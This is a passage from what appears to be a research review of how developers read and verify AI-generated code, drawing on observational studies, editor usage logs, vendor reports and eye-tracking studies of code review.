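In studies of larger AI-written changes, researchers have mostly labelled developers' activities themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the research organisation METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial's main result was that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

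Developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video at a resolution of about ten seconds. They dropped recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 84 hours of video in 74 recordings, 44 of them from tasks in which AI was allowed.

In those 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The retained recordings averaged 68 minutes, so 9% is about six minutes per recording. Developers used no AI in 16.4% of the labelled recordings where they could have. If the 9% includes those recordings, the share for tasks that involved AI would be closer to 11%.

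The 9% includes time spent fixing the code as well as reading it, and it may leave out reading that the researchers labelled as testing, debugging or looking for information. It also includes time spent on code that the developers threw away, since they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. The developers could use chat, autocomplete or an agent, so the figure is not specific to agents.

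Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The labels can neither confirm nor refute this, because a screen recording does not show which lines a person read. The developers' accounts warrant some caution because they also estimated that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, although misjudging a duration is a different error from misremembering a habit.

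Becker's developers spent a smaller share of their time on review than Mozannar's Copilot users in 2022, who spent 22.4% on verifying suggestions alone, but the figures aren't comparable. Mozannar's participants worked on short exercises in which a suggestion could appear at any pause, and they labelled their own thoughts. Becker's developers worked for an hour or more in projects they knew well, and the researchers labelled only what was visible.

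### Watching an agent and opening its code

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten developers with several years of professional experience while they worked with GitHub Copilot's agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developers worked on an unfamiliar web application for tracking golf rounds, which had about 67,000 lines of code. In sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes, they built a series of forms for creating a tournament. They could run the automated tests but not read them, and they had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next.

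Two researchers labelled each moment of the screen recordings with one of fourteen states. They first labelled the same 20% of the video separately, and their agreement was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. They then divided the remaining recordings between them.

One of the states was monitoring the agent while it read files, edited them or ran commands. Qiao and colleagues report results for four groups of developers, split by whether they were above the median in tests passed and in a score for understanding. One figure in the table, the 17.4% in the first row, was calculated from the others.

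| Developers | Tests passed, of 136 | Understanding, of 14 | Time monitoring the agent | Time viewing source code | Prompts asking the agent to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with many tests passed, good explanations | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% | 1.5% | 17.4% |
| One with many tests passed, no explanation | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | Rarely | 29.5% |
| One with few tests passed, a good explanation | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
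| Four with few tests passed, weaker explanations | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% | 7.7% | 20.0% |

The ten developers spent an average of about 19% of the session monitoring, or 26 minutes of a full-length session. They spent about 4% viewing source code. One person accounted for most of the 7.7% in the last row. The four developers in the first row had the code open for about two minutes out of 135.

The two-minute figure means that these developers seldom opened the source files to browse or read them, but they could also see code at other times. The researchers had separate states for reading Copilot's replies and previews of its edits, and for reviewing generated changes before accepting or rejecting them. Code can also scroll past while a developer is monitoring the agent. All these states should be considered before concluding that someone ignored the code.

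The 19% monitoring figure also needs careful comparison with the 4% of time that Becker's developers spent waiting. Qiao's scheme counts time as monitoring when an agent is running and the developer is looking at its window. Becker's eight broad labels include one for waiting for the AI but none for watching it. The difference may therefore come partly from labelling the same activity differently, and partly from newer agents that work longer without a pause.

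### Asking for a check and making one

Qiao and colleagues also classified the developers' 380 prompts by whether they asked the agent to verify its work. There were three levels:

- **V0:** the prompt did not ask for a check.
- **V1:** it asked for one without giving a reason.
- **V2:** it asked for one because of a specific problem, symptom, suspicion or risk.

These levels describe what developers requested from the agent. A developer who writes "make sure this works" and does nothing more has reached V1 without checking anything. The researchers recorded developers' own checks separately, as time spent running command-line tests, using the application, using the browser's debugging tools and reviewing the agent's output.

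The two groups that asked the agent for the most checks spent the least time testing on the command line. They may have handed this work over to the agent, or they may have asked for more checks because their code kept failing. The researchers did not trace the order of prompts and actions, so the study can't separate these explanations. When the researchers split the sample by understanding alone, developers with low scores asked for a check in 21.9% of prompts, compared with 15.2% for the rest. The share of time spent on each kind of checking that developers did themselves differed by no more than 4.8 percentage points.

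Developers who bring their own work seem to check more closely. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 professionals with at least three years of experience. Between August and October 2025, each participant worked for 45 minutes on a task of their own choosing with the agent they normally used, explaining what they were doing as they went. The researchers labelled the strategies that developers used in the sessions but did not time their activities.

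Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Five of these nine also checked the result on the command line, two checked it in the program's user interface, and the other two checked mainly by reading diffs. When they wanted something changed, five of the nine prompted the agent again and four edited the code by hand.

Three developers, all working outside their usual field, did not necessarily review the code. They judged the agent by how the program behaved and by the decisions the agent announced. Two refused to let it install extra packages, and the third used a debugger to find out why its code misbehaved. The last of the 13 used the agent only to explain the design of a program he was rewriting himself, so he had no generated code to check.

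Developers gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither had the agent carry out more than six at once. Working in small steps probably made close review easier, because developers could read each change in full before the next request.

Familiarity with the code could plausibly explain the difference between the nine and the three, but the evidence is thin. The researchers describe all nine as working within their expertise, yet elsewhere in the paper they list one of the nine as working outside it. The developers also knew that researchers were watching, and most were recruited through the researchers' own networks.

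Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 other developers about their habits, but did not observe them working. The respondents, who came from GitHub projects related to AI, said they changed an agent's code about half the time on average, and one claimed to "read every line of code before accepting". The paper compares the nine out of 13, or 69%, with the three quarters of Becker's developers who said they read every line. The first figure comes from observation and the second from self-reports, so their similarity is weak support for either.

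The paper's summary that professionals "validate all agentic outputs" is accurate for the observed sessions only if running the program counts as validation. The three developers working on something unfamiliar went straight to checking the result against what they wanted and may not have read the code. Qiao's developers, who were also new to their code, seem to have worked similarly.

### A visible window is not proof of attention

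All labels made by researchers share a weakness, because an open window, a moving cursor or a scrolling page does not prove that the developer is paying attention. A developer can leave the agent's window open for ten minutes while reading messages on a phone, and the recording will look the same as ten minutes of careful monitoring. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that monitoring time may overstate attention.

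Reading can also be mistaken for idleness, because the screen stays still when someone studies a diff without touching the mouse. In Becker's recordings, developers spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle, with no visible activity on the screen, when they could use AI. They may have been resting or away from their desks, but some of them may have been reading.

Labelled recordings therefore provide firm evidence only that code was on the screen. Qiao and colleagues suggest using an eye tracker during recording, which would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

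Asking developers to explain the code tests the result of their attention, which avoids the problem of measuring attention directly. After each task, Qiao and colleagues asked the developers to describe how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Three language models graded the answers independently, and the majority grade was used. The models compared each explanation of a solution with the developer's submitted code. The score covers the first two tasks and has a maximum of 14.

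In the study's two clearest cases of a mismatch between working code and understanding, one developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, saying "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10.

The developers who scored above the median had spent 27% of their time monitoring the agent, and the others 11%. This would fit the idea that people learn how a change works by watching an agent make it. One developer in the first group monitored for 39.6% of the session, but the gap is still 13 points without that person.

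A difference between two groups of five is weak evidence. The dividing line fell between scores of 9 and 10, so several developers on either side had similar understanding. The activity figures also cover all the tasks, including later ones not counted in the understanding score. Understanding may also lead to monitoring, since a developer who already understands the task may find it easier to follow what the agent is doing. The researchers present the pattern as a description of their sample and advise against generalising from it.

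### One suggestion and one long change

Labels are most informative about a single suggestion, because a label such as "verifying" or "deferring thought" covers only a few seconds between two logged events. A researcher can tell, for example, that a developer accepted two lines after four seconds, planned to check them, and then spent another 20 seconds doing so. The main weakness is that the labels depend on the developer's memory and candour.

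When an agent makes a long change, researchers usually learn only how the developer's time was divided across the whole session. If the developer spent nine per cent of it, or six minutes, on review, researchers cannot tell which changes received that time. The developer could have spent all six minutes on one difficult function and approved the rest unread, or given every file the same quick look. Putting off review no longer distinguishes a particular group of changes either, because developers now normally check the code after the agent has edited the files.

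The total review time in a session can still set a rough upper limit on how much code a developer read. In the labelling experiment by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers spent between 1.6 and 3.3 seconds per line on blocks marked as AI-generated. At those speeds, the six minutes of review in Becker's recordings would cover about 110 to 230 lines, or fewer if developers spent part of that time fixing the code.

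The same calculation for the two minutes that Qiao's first group spent viewing source code gives a limit of about 40 to 75 lines. Their second task alone required a form with validation, file uploads, a user search and a way to save everything, which would normally take more code than that. They may have read some of it in edit previews or while the agent was working. The limit would be much tighter if a study reported the total time that code was visible in any state, along with the number of lines changed. Such a study could show that a developer had not read a change in full, but it could not show that they had, because they may not have been paying attention to the code on screen.

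### Several agents at once

Even these totals depend on the assumption that a developer works on one thing at a time. METR (2026) reported that this assumption had become a problem in its next productivity experiment, which began in August 2025 and collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Developers recorded how long each task took, but METR considers these times unreliable for those who ran several agents at once. Some said they found it hard to report their time because they would work on an unrelated task while an agent was busy.

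METR was more concerned that many developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. The timing problem matters more here because measuring inspection requires linking time spent to a particular change.

Suppose a developer starts agent A on a bug fix and agent B on a new feature, and both agents run for 20 minutes. The developer spends the first 12 minutes reading an older change and the next 8 watching B, then reviews A's fix for 3 minutes and B's feature for 10. The bug fix has an elapsed time of 23 minutes, but the developer spent only 3 minutes on it. If the developer reports elapsed time for both tasks, the total is 56 minutes (23 for the fix and 33 for the feature), although only 33 minutes passed.

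A screen recording avoids this double counting because it shows which window was open at each moment. But the person labelling it must now assign every stretch to a task as well as an activity. If the scheme allows only one state at a time, they must also choose between reviewing one agent's change and waiting for another agent, even when the developer is doing both. The label for the 8 minutes spent watching B would be monitoring, although the developer may have been thinking about the bug that A was fixing.

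## Usage logs from completion tools and coding agents

Recorded sessions cover a few dozen developers for an hour or two each. The companies that run AI coding tools have logs from thousands of people over many months of ordinary work, but these logs are much less detailed.

*Usage Analytics*, the guide to Cursor's team dashboard, lists typical counts, including the number of inline suggestions a user accepted, agent-written lines the user accepted, and AI-written lines the user later committed to the project's version history. These counts can yield an acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, and a survival rate, the share of accepted or generated code still present later.

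Neither rate measures reading. Suppose two developers each see 100 suggestions and accept 20. The first reads 90 and rejects 70 of them after considering them. The second recognises 20 lines they were about to type, accepts those and never looks at the rest. Both have an acceptance rate of 20%, although the first read more than four times as many suggestions as the second.

### What users did with accepted suggestions

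In an early study of Ansible Lightspeed, a tool from Red Hat and IBM, researchers kept tracking suggestions after users accepted them. Ansible is a language for automating the set-up and management of computer systems. The user describes a task in a line of plain English and presses Enter, and Lightspeed shows the suggested code in grey. The suggestions averaged six lines.

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from April 2023 to May 2024 for the 3,910 people, out of 10,696, who used the tool on more than one day. The researchers' software compared each accepted suggestion with the user's later file to see how much of the suggestion had changed.

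| What happened to the suggestion | Number | Share of all suggestions | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not accepted | 21,161 | 34.1% | |
| Accepted and left unchanged | 24,811 | 40.0% | 60.6% |
| Accepted, less than half edited | 5,672 | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Accepted, half or more edited | 2,713 | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Accepted, few edits but a different module | 306 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% | 18.2% |

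Users initially accepted 65.9% of the suggestions. Sahoo and colleagues call this rate misleading and propose a "strong acceptance rate", which excludes the suggestions in the last three rows of the table. They count a suggestion as rejected if the user changed its module, even if the rest stayed the same, because the module determines what action an Ansible task performs. The strong acceptance rate was 49.1%. Deletions account for 71% of the difference between the two rates, and heavy editing for about a quarter.

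The researchers could not tell why users deleted suggestions. They suggest that grey text is hard to review in the editor, so some users accepted a suggestion to read it properly and then removed it. Others may have been trying out different descriptions. The first explanation matches the habit of deferring thought that Mozannar and colleagues saw among Copilot users. If it is right, users did read many of the suggestions they deleted, but only after the log had recorded them as accepted.

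Edits are also some evidence of reading. A user who changes one value in a six-line task has very probably looked at that line, and perhaps at its neighbours. But an edit doesn't necessarily mean the user found a mistake. In 1,710 cases, users changed the module in a Lightspeed suggestion they had accepted, and in a fifth of these they only shortened its name. Lightspeed always wrote the full name, as good practice recommends, but some users evidently preferred the short one.

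Users left three in five accepted suggestions unchanged. This is the largest group, but it gives the least information about reading because it must include both code that users checked word by word and code that they never looked at again. A strong acceptance rate measures usefulness better than the ordinary rate, but it can't distinguish these cases either.

### Acceptance rates depend on when the tool speaks up

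Sahoo and colleagues compare Lightspeed's 65.9% with published rates for general tools: 25% for single lines and 34% for longer completions at Google, about 23% to 31% for GitHub Copilot depending on the language, and 22% for CodeCompose, Meta's internal tool. Lightspeed's users had just described what they wanted and were waiting for it, while general completion tools also offer code to people who have not asked for any. The gap therefore does not show that Lightspeed's users were less careful or that its code was twice as good.

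In a small experiment reported in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) built a completion tool for VS Code and varied how long it waited before showing a suggestion. Nine experienced developers in a university research setting used it in their daily work. In the first phase, the tool made a suggestion after every keystroke. In the second, it waited for a fixed time between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, which the researchers varied from day to day. In the third, it adjusted the wait every minute, shortening it when the developer had recently accepted many suggestions and lengthening it when they had accepted few.

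| Waiting time | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected within 0.3 seconds, as a share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The acceptance rate almost quadrupled even though developers accepted fewer suggestions in total, mostly because the tool made far fewer. Each phase lasted "at least 2 weeks", so the phases may have differed in length, and the totals don't show whether developers accepted fewer suggestions per day. Still, a company can raise its acceptance rate a great deal by withholding suggestions, without any change in how developers read the ones they see.

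The evidence that the adaptive wait improved on the fixed wait is weaker. The p-value of 0.045 comes from a test that assumes the suggestions are independent, but they all went to the same nine people. The phases also always came in the same order.

### The 0.3-second cutoff

The last column of the table counts what Al Awad and colleagues call blind rejections, suggestions that the developer dismissed without reading. They log the decision time for every suggestion and treat any rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind. They chose this limit because fast rejections in their pilot studies were consistently blind, but they give no details of how they established that.

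The 0.3-second limit is plausible because a single fixation took about 0.28 seconds in Al Madi's experiment, which leaves no time to decide what to do and press a key. Many of these rejections probably weren't decisions, since the developer was in the middle of typing a word and had already begun the next keystroke when the grey text appeared.

The abstract reports that blind rejections fell from 8.3% to 0.36%, which slightly understates the change because the first number is a share of all suggestions and the second is a share of rejected ones. Blind rejections fell from 8.3% to 0.3% of all suggestions, or from 8.7% to 0.36% of rejections, with the 0.36% based on three events.

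Blind rejections give only a minimum count of unread suggestions, because the cutoff catches only the most obvious cases. Alakmeh and colleagues found with an eye tracker that developers never looked at about half of the suggestions they received, whereas even the most intrusive version of Al Awad's tool produced only 8.3% blind rejections. The tools and participants differed, but a large gap is expected because a suggestion that stays on the screen unseen for three seconds has the same decision time as one that the developer considered for three seconds and rejected.

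Al Awad and colleagues apply no such cutoff to acceptance, although their log would allow one because it also records decision times for accepted suggestions. A blind acceptance matters more, since the unread code enters the program, but it would be harder to define. A developer who accepts a line after 0.4 seconds may have recognised exactly what they were about to type, or may have pressed Tab to indent the line just as a suggestion appeared.

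A single time limit would also be too lenient for long suggestions. At 1.6 seconds per line, the faster of the reading speeds for labelled code in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, a ten-line block takes 16 seconds to read. A log study could instead set the limit by length, so that a ten-line suggestion accepted after one second counts as unread at that point. It would then have to look for signs of later reading, because developers often verify code after they accept it.

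### Predicting a decision before the code appears

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (January 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues investigated what distinguishes accepted suggestions from rejected ones. They used about 66,000 log entries, covering six months, from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company that has its own completion tool.

The study tested dozens of features in three groups: the developer's behaviour over the previous seven days, the same kind of history for the project, and the circumstances of the individual suggestion. A feature counted as significant if the difference between accepted and rejected suggestions was larger than chance would explain and above a minimum size.

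Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had recently accepted more suggestions and a larger share of them. Acceptance was also more likely in projects where it was common and where there was less existing code before the cursor. Developers who accepted suggestions had longer pauses between them and had waited longer for the tool to generate them. A suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it, the time of day and the time the tool took to produce it were not significantly associated with acceptance. Developers did, however, accept more suggestions in older versions of the editor.

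Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features to predict the developer's decision before the suggestion appeared. They trained it on the first 80% of the entries and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.3% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because developers rejected most suggestions. The published accuracy for each kind of decision implies that they accepted only about 10% of those in the test:

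0.864 × share accepted + 0.985 × share rejected = 0.973

A program that always predicted rejection would therefore have been right about 90% of the time. On a second test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the network was right 92.2% of the time.

The editor version and the developer's past acceptance ratio contributed most to accuracy. Removing the editor version lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 89.9% on the first test set and from 92.2% to 82.6% on the second. Removing the acceptance ratio lowered it to 90.8% and 88.3%, respectively.

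The editor version is a proxy for the language model's version, which the company would not disclose. According to the company, the model became less useful as editors and code libraries diverged from its training data. But the editor version also changes over time, so the feature could reflect anything else that changed during the six months, such as developers losing interest in a new tool.

Developers may be reading the code carefully rather than deciding out of habit, even though the network predicted their decisions without seeing it. A developer who works on an unusual project, where the tool is usually wrong, might read every suggestion carefully and reject nine in ten. Their decisions would be just as predictable as those of someone who ignores the tool. The study does show that acceptance rates depend heavily on who the developer is and which version of the tool they are using, so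 a change in the rate is poor evidence of a change in how closely people inspect code.

The company's log could not settle the question. The fields that Jiang and colleagues describe include when the tool started generating a suggestion and how long that took, but not when the developer responded. Without that time, researchers can't calculate how long a developer took to decide or set a cutoff for fast rejections. The log's closest measure of inspection is the share of a suggestion's length that the developer accepted, since someone who keeps two lines out of five has at least distinguished those two from the rest.

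### Two years of logs from 800 developers

Companies can also log everything a developer does in the editor, not just responses to suggestions. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such logs from JetBrains editors. The study followed 800 devices from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, to autumn 2024, and analysed about 152 million events.

Half of the devices belonged to "AI users", who had used the company's AI Assistant at least once a month from April to October 2024. The other half had never used it. The researchers counted five kinds of action for each device in each month and fitted a model to each count:

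count ~ group × month + (1 | device)

The last term gives each device its own starting level, so a heavy typist does not distort the trend. The product of group and month lets the two groups have different trends.

| Action | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions, including backspace and undo | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 |
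| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

These numbers are month-to-month changes. At +102 a month, an AI user would make about 2,300 more deletions per month by the end of the two years than at the start. AI users also added more deletions relative to typing, about 17 for every 100 additional characters, compared with about 10 for non-users. This fits the idea that AI users revise more. But one deletion can be a single backspace or the removal of a whole block, and according to JetBrains' own summary of the study, *Understanding AI’s Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), the telemetry records how many characters developers type but not which ones. The counts therefore can't show whether a developer deleted an assistant's code or their own typing mistakes.

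The comparison of window switching is less clear than the table suggests. Sergeyuk and colleagues interpret the negative interaction effect as the decline of 7.6 among non-users, but in a model of this kind, the interaction is normally the difference between the two groups' trends. If 7.6 is that difference, the two groups still moved in opposite directions, but non-users' switching fell by only 1.2 a month.

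The way the researchers chose the groups may have created part of the difference. AI users had to be active in every one of the last seven months, while non-users only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers also entered a zero for any month when a device recorded no action of a given kind. A non-user who switched to another computer for part of 2024 would therefore pull the group's trend down, while no AI user could be absent in the last seven months. The counts are also not adjusted for hours worked, so people who spent more time in the editor would tend to have higher counts of typing, deleting and switching.

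Some "non-users" must have been using other AI tools, since more respondents to the survey that accompanied the log analysis used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot than JetBrains' own assistant. Sergeyuk and colleagues say they were looking for patterns of change and did not try to isolate the effect of AI.

### What the JetBrains counts say about reading

Researchers can only infer reading from logged actions that may accompany it, such as returning to the editor. While away, the developer may have been reading an answer in ChatGPT, which counts as inspection if the answer was code, or may have been looking at documentation or answering a colleague. Developers who read a change on GitHub also leave the editor for a browser, so the editor records this careful inspection only as an absence followed by a return.

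Sergeyuk and colleagues treat debugging as a sign of code quality, reasoning that developers debug more when they run into defects or feel uncertain. It can also be a sign that developers are checking what the code does. AI users started about as many debugging sessions at the end of the study as at the beginning, although they were typing much more, so they debugged less per character typed. This could mean that they checked less, that the code had fewer problems, or that they ran it in ways the count doesn't include. The log data can't distinguish between these explanations.

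The survey of 62 developers is better evidence about attitudes than about behaviour. One respondent with three to five years of experience said of AI-generated code, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy." Half of the respondents thought AI had not changed how often they edited their code, and 53% saw no change in how often they switched context.

JetBrains's conclusion that developers are largely unaware of the changes in their behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the survey respondents were not the people whose logs the researchers had analysed. The survey went to members of a research panel who already described themselves as users of AI tools, and about 5% of the 1,231 people invited completed it. The trends in the logs are averages over 400 devices, and half of those devices could have shown no increase in editing. To show that developers misjudge their own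 habits, researchers would have to compare each person's answers with that person's log.

### From accepted suggestions to committed changes

A coding agent, unlike a completion tool, can edit a dozen files before the developer looks at any of them. The developer may then explicitly accept the diff in the editor, or keep working and commit the result.

The most widely quoted measure of this comes from Cursor's *Developer Habits Report* of spring 2026, which is said to show that the share of agent changes developers committed without separately accepting the diff rose from 7% on January 1 to 36.3% on May 16. Cursor's Insights page (Cursor, 2026) lists "the shift to automation" as one of five themes in its introduction to the report but does not display the series.

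In the software-engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely described the result as a jump from 10% to around 40% "in just a month". The heading refers to AI changes "accepted without manual review", and the text to developers "who no longer personally check the code". Both descriptions go beyond the definition, and they use different units, changes in the heading and developers in the text.

In practice, counting changes gives very different results from counting developers, because a small group does most of the work with agents. According to Cursor, the most engaged 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all token use over four weeks. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Suppose that in a group of 100 developers, the ten heaviest users make 60% of the changes and skip the separate acceptance for 55% of them, while the other 90 skip it for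 8% of theirs. The group would then skip it for 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 8% ≈ 36% of changes, although 90 of the 100 developers separately accept 92% of theirs.

### Where else a developer can read the change

Developers who skip the acceptance step in the editor may still read the code elsewhere. Some prefer to wait until the agent has finished and read a Git diff of everything that has changed since the last commit, because it shows the final result without each intermediate edit. Others read the changes in a pull request, where a colleague may read them too. The Cursor series counts changes read in these ways together with changes that nobody read.

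Assuming that developers read the changes they accept is as likely to be wrong as assuming that they don't read changes that go through without a separate acceptance. A developer can accept a diff with one click without reading it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 36 of 100 changes go through without a separate acceptance, and developers read 60% of those in Git or a pull request. About 14 remain unread. If developers accept 30% of the other 64 without reading them, about 19 of the accepted changes are unread, which is more than among the changes without a recorded acceptance.

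Gergely links the jump to the release of two new models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Better models could well lead people to approve fewer changes manually, but a new default setting or a redesigned interface would also produce an abrupt jump. Work could also have moved to cloud agents, which run on a remote computer and deliver a pull request. If the series includes these agents, developers never had the chance to accept some of the diffs in the editor. A breakdown by product feature and setting would help separate these causes.

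Cursor is also reporting on its own product, so it decides what to count and benefits from evidence that developers trust agents enough to stop approving each edit. Sonar, which sells automated code review, has the opposite interest. It published a survey in which only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Although both results seem to show that a good deal of code goes in unchecked, Cursor logged clicks while Sonar asked developers about their habits. The other 52% in Sonar's survey would include a developer who checks 95% of the time.

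Cursor's users are not typical of developers either. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a worldwide survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, put Cursor's share at 12%. People who choose an editor built around AI may be more willing than others to let an agent work unsupervised.

### How much there is to read

Cursor's figures on how much code users generate may be more informative about reading than its acceptance figures. According to Gergely's account of the report, the median user generates about 700 lines a week, a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000, and one at the 99th between 30,000 and 40,000. The table estimates how long it would take to read a week's code at 1.6 to 3.3 seconds per line, the reading speeds from Khojah and colleagues' labelled blocks.

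| Cursor user | Lines generated per week | Time to read them all once |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 700 | 19 to 39 minutes |
| 90th percentile | 9,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 99th percentile | 30,000 to 40,000 | 13 to 37 hours |

The median user could easily read all the generated code. A user at the 99th percentile would need between a third and nearly all of a 40-hour week to read it, while also directing the agents that produce it. It is very unlikely that most of these heavy users read every generated line at the speed of Khojah's reviewers. They could read faster, since those reviewers were looking at unfamiliar code and a lot of generated code is repetitive. Much of it also never reaches the finished program.

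Other figures from Cursor are consistent with this. Between the first week of January 2026 and the latest update of its index, the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled and the median size of a pull request more than doubled. A reviewer who still spent the same time on a median pull request would now have less than half as long for each line. In the most engaged group, 86.6% of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. The developers with the most code to read are thus also those whose reading time is hardest to match to a particular change.

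### Collections of real agent sessions

Researchers outside the tool companies have begun collecting transcripts of agent sessions. Two collections from 2026 cover 11,579 sessions in editors and 6,000 at the command line. In the command-line sessions, 44% of the code agents produced remained at the commit.

An agent often writes a function, runs the tests and rewrites the function when they fail, so its first version disappears without any action by the developer. A 44% survival rate therefore does not mean that developers read the agents' code and rejected 56% of it. The figure also isn't comparable with the 74% of accepted Lightspeed suggestions that met the researchers' standard for strong acceptance. Users had chosen to put each of those suggestions into the file, and only their own edits could remove them.

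Survival does help estimate how much code needs reading. If the same 44% applied to Cursor's heaviest users, those at the 99th percentile would have 13,000 to 18,000 lines left to read each week, which would take 6 to 16 hours at the speeds above. That is more manageable but still a large commitment.

Code that developers keep may have been checked carefully or not at all. A transcript contains the developer's messages and the agent's actions. If the developer quotes a faulty line back to the agent, that is good evidence that they saw the line. But a developer who reads a diff, finds nothing wrong and moves on to the next request leaves the same transcript as one who never opened the diff.

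The companies that run the agents have far larger collections. Anthropic (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, while Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Researchers can use such a sample to describe what people ask agents to do, but they can't use it to follow one developer from an agent's finished change until the developer reopens the file, perhaps days later.

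For cloud agents, the equivalent of an acceptance rate is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that are merged. Cursor reports that in June 2026 about a third of single-request conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations with 12 or more requests. Projects merged 67% of the pull requests from the single-request conversations and 59% of those from the longest ones. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22 merged pull requests per 100 single-request conversations and at least 47 per 100 of the longest.

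Longer conversations may indicate closer inspection, if developers send each further message in response to something they noticed in the code. They may also mean that the task was larger or that the agent kept failing. The slightly lower merge rate would fit either of the last two explanations, but it could also mean that people who had followed the work closely were more willing to abandon it. Cursor counts the turns in each conversation, but separating these cases would require the content of the messages and a record of whether anyone opened the diff between them.

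## Whether more reading goes with more errors caught and better understanding

Reading times, even when measured to the millisecond, don't show whether a developer caught errors or understood the code. A developer may spend a long time on a function because they are careful or because they are confused, and may spend little time on it because they neglected it or recognized it quickly. To learn whether more reading helps, researchers also need to record an outcome, such as whether the developer found an error or could explain the code afterwards.

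Few studies of AI-generated code test whether developers who read more catch more errors or understand the code better. Khojah and colleagues did not score whether reviewers caught the planted errors. Tang and colleagues counted repaired bugs, and their informed group looked longer and fixed more, but the longer looking may not have caused the extra fixes. Older research on code review tests the link more directly because the participants' only task was to find errors.

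### The first scan of a program

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006), Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues had five graduate students look for errors in six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one logical error, such as a loop that stops one number too early, and the students knew there was exactly one. They had five minutes per program.

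Students tended to read the whole program quickly from top to bottom and then return to particular parts. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Uwano and colleagues called this first pass the scan and timed it from the start of the review until the student had looked at 80% of the non-blank lines. Students whose scan took less than 0.8 times the average scan time needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the error. Those with longer scans found it faster than average.

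The researchers concluded that a careful scan helps reviewers pick out suspicious lines. But noticing the error could also lengthen the scan, because a student who stops to study the faulty line will take longer to reach 80% of the lines and will then report the error quickly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by excluding time spent on the faulty line when they measure the scan.

The evidence is also thin. Five people did 30 reviews, of which 27 were usable, and there was no significance test. The outcome was the time students took to find an error, not the number of errors they found. *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance in Software Review* describes the same 30 reviews, so it does not add a second experiment.

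Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, studied the same question with participants of differing skill. Experts did better than novices and had shorter scan times. The apparent contradiction with the earlier result may arise because the two experiments compared different people. A longer scan may help someone of a given skill, while an expert takes in the same code in less time. A study that mixes experts and novices could therefore find that people who read less catch more errors, even if every participant would have done better by reading longer.

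### Experience and the order of files

Later work supports the idea that experience affects detection. Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, recorded 34 people reviewing eight short programs, some of which had no errors. Error detection correlated with years of programming (0.62). Morisaki, Taguchi and Matsumoto (2012), in *An Empirical Evaluation on the Impact of Reviewers' Experience and Review Time*, gave 66 people a code change to review. They found no significant link between review time and understanding of the change, but reviewing experience made a large difference. Working memory may matter too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an experiment in which reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding errors that involve several parts of a program.

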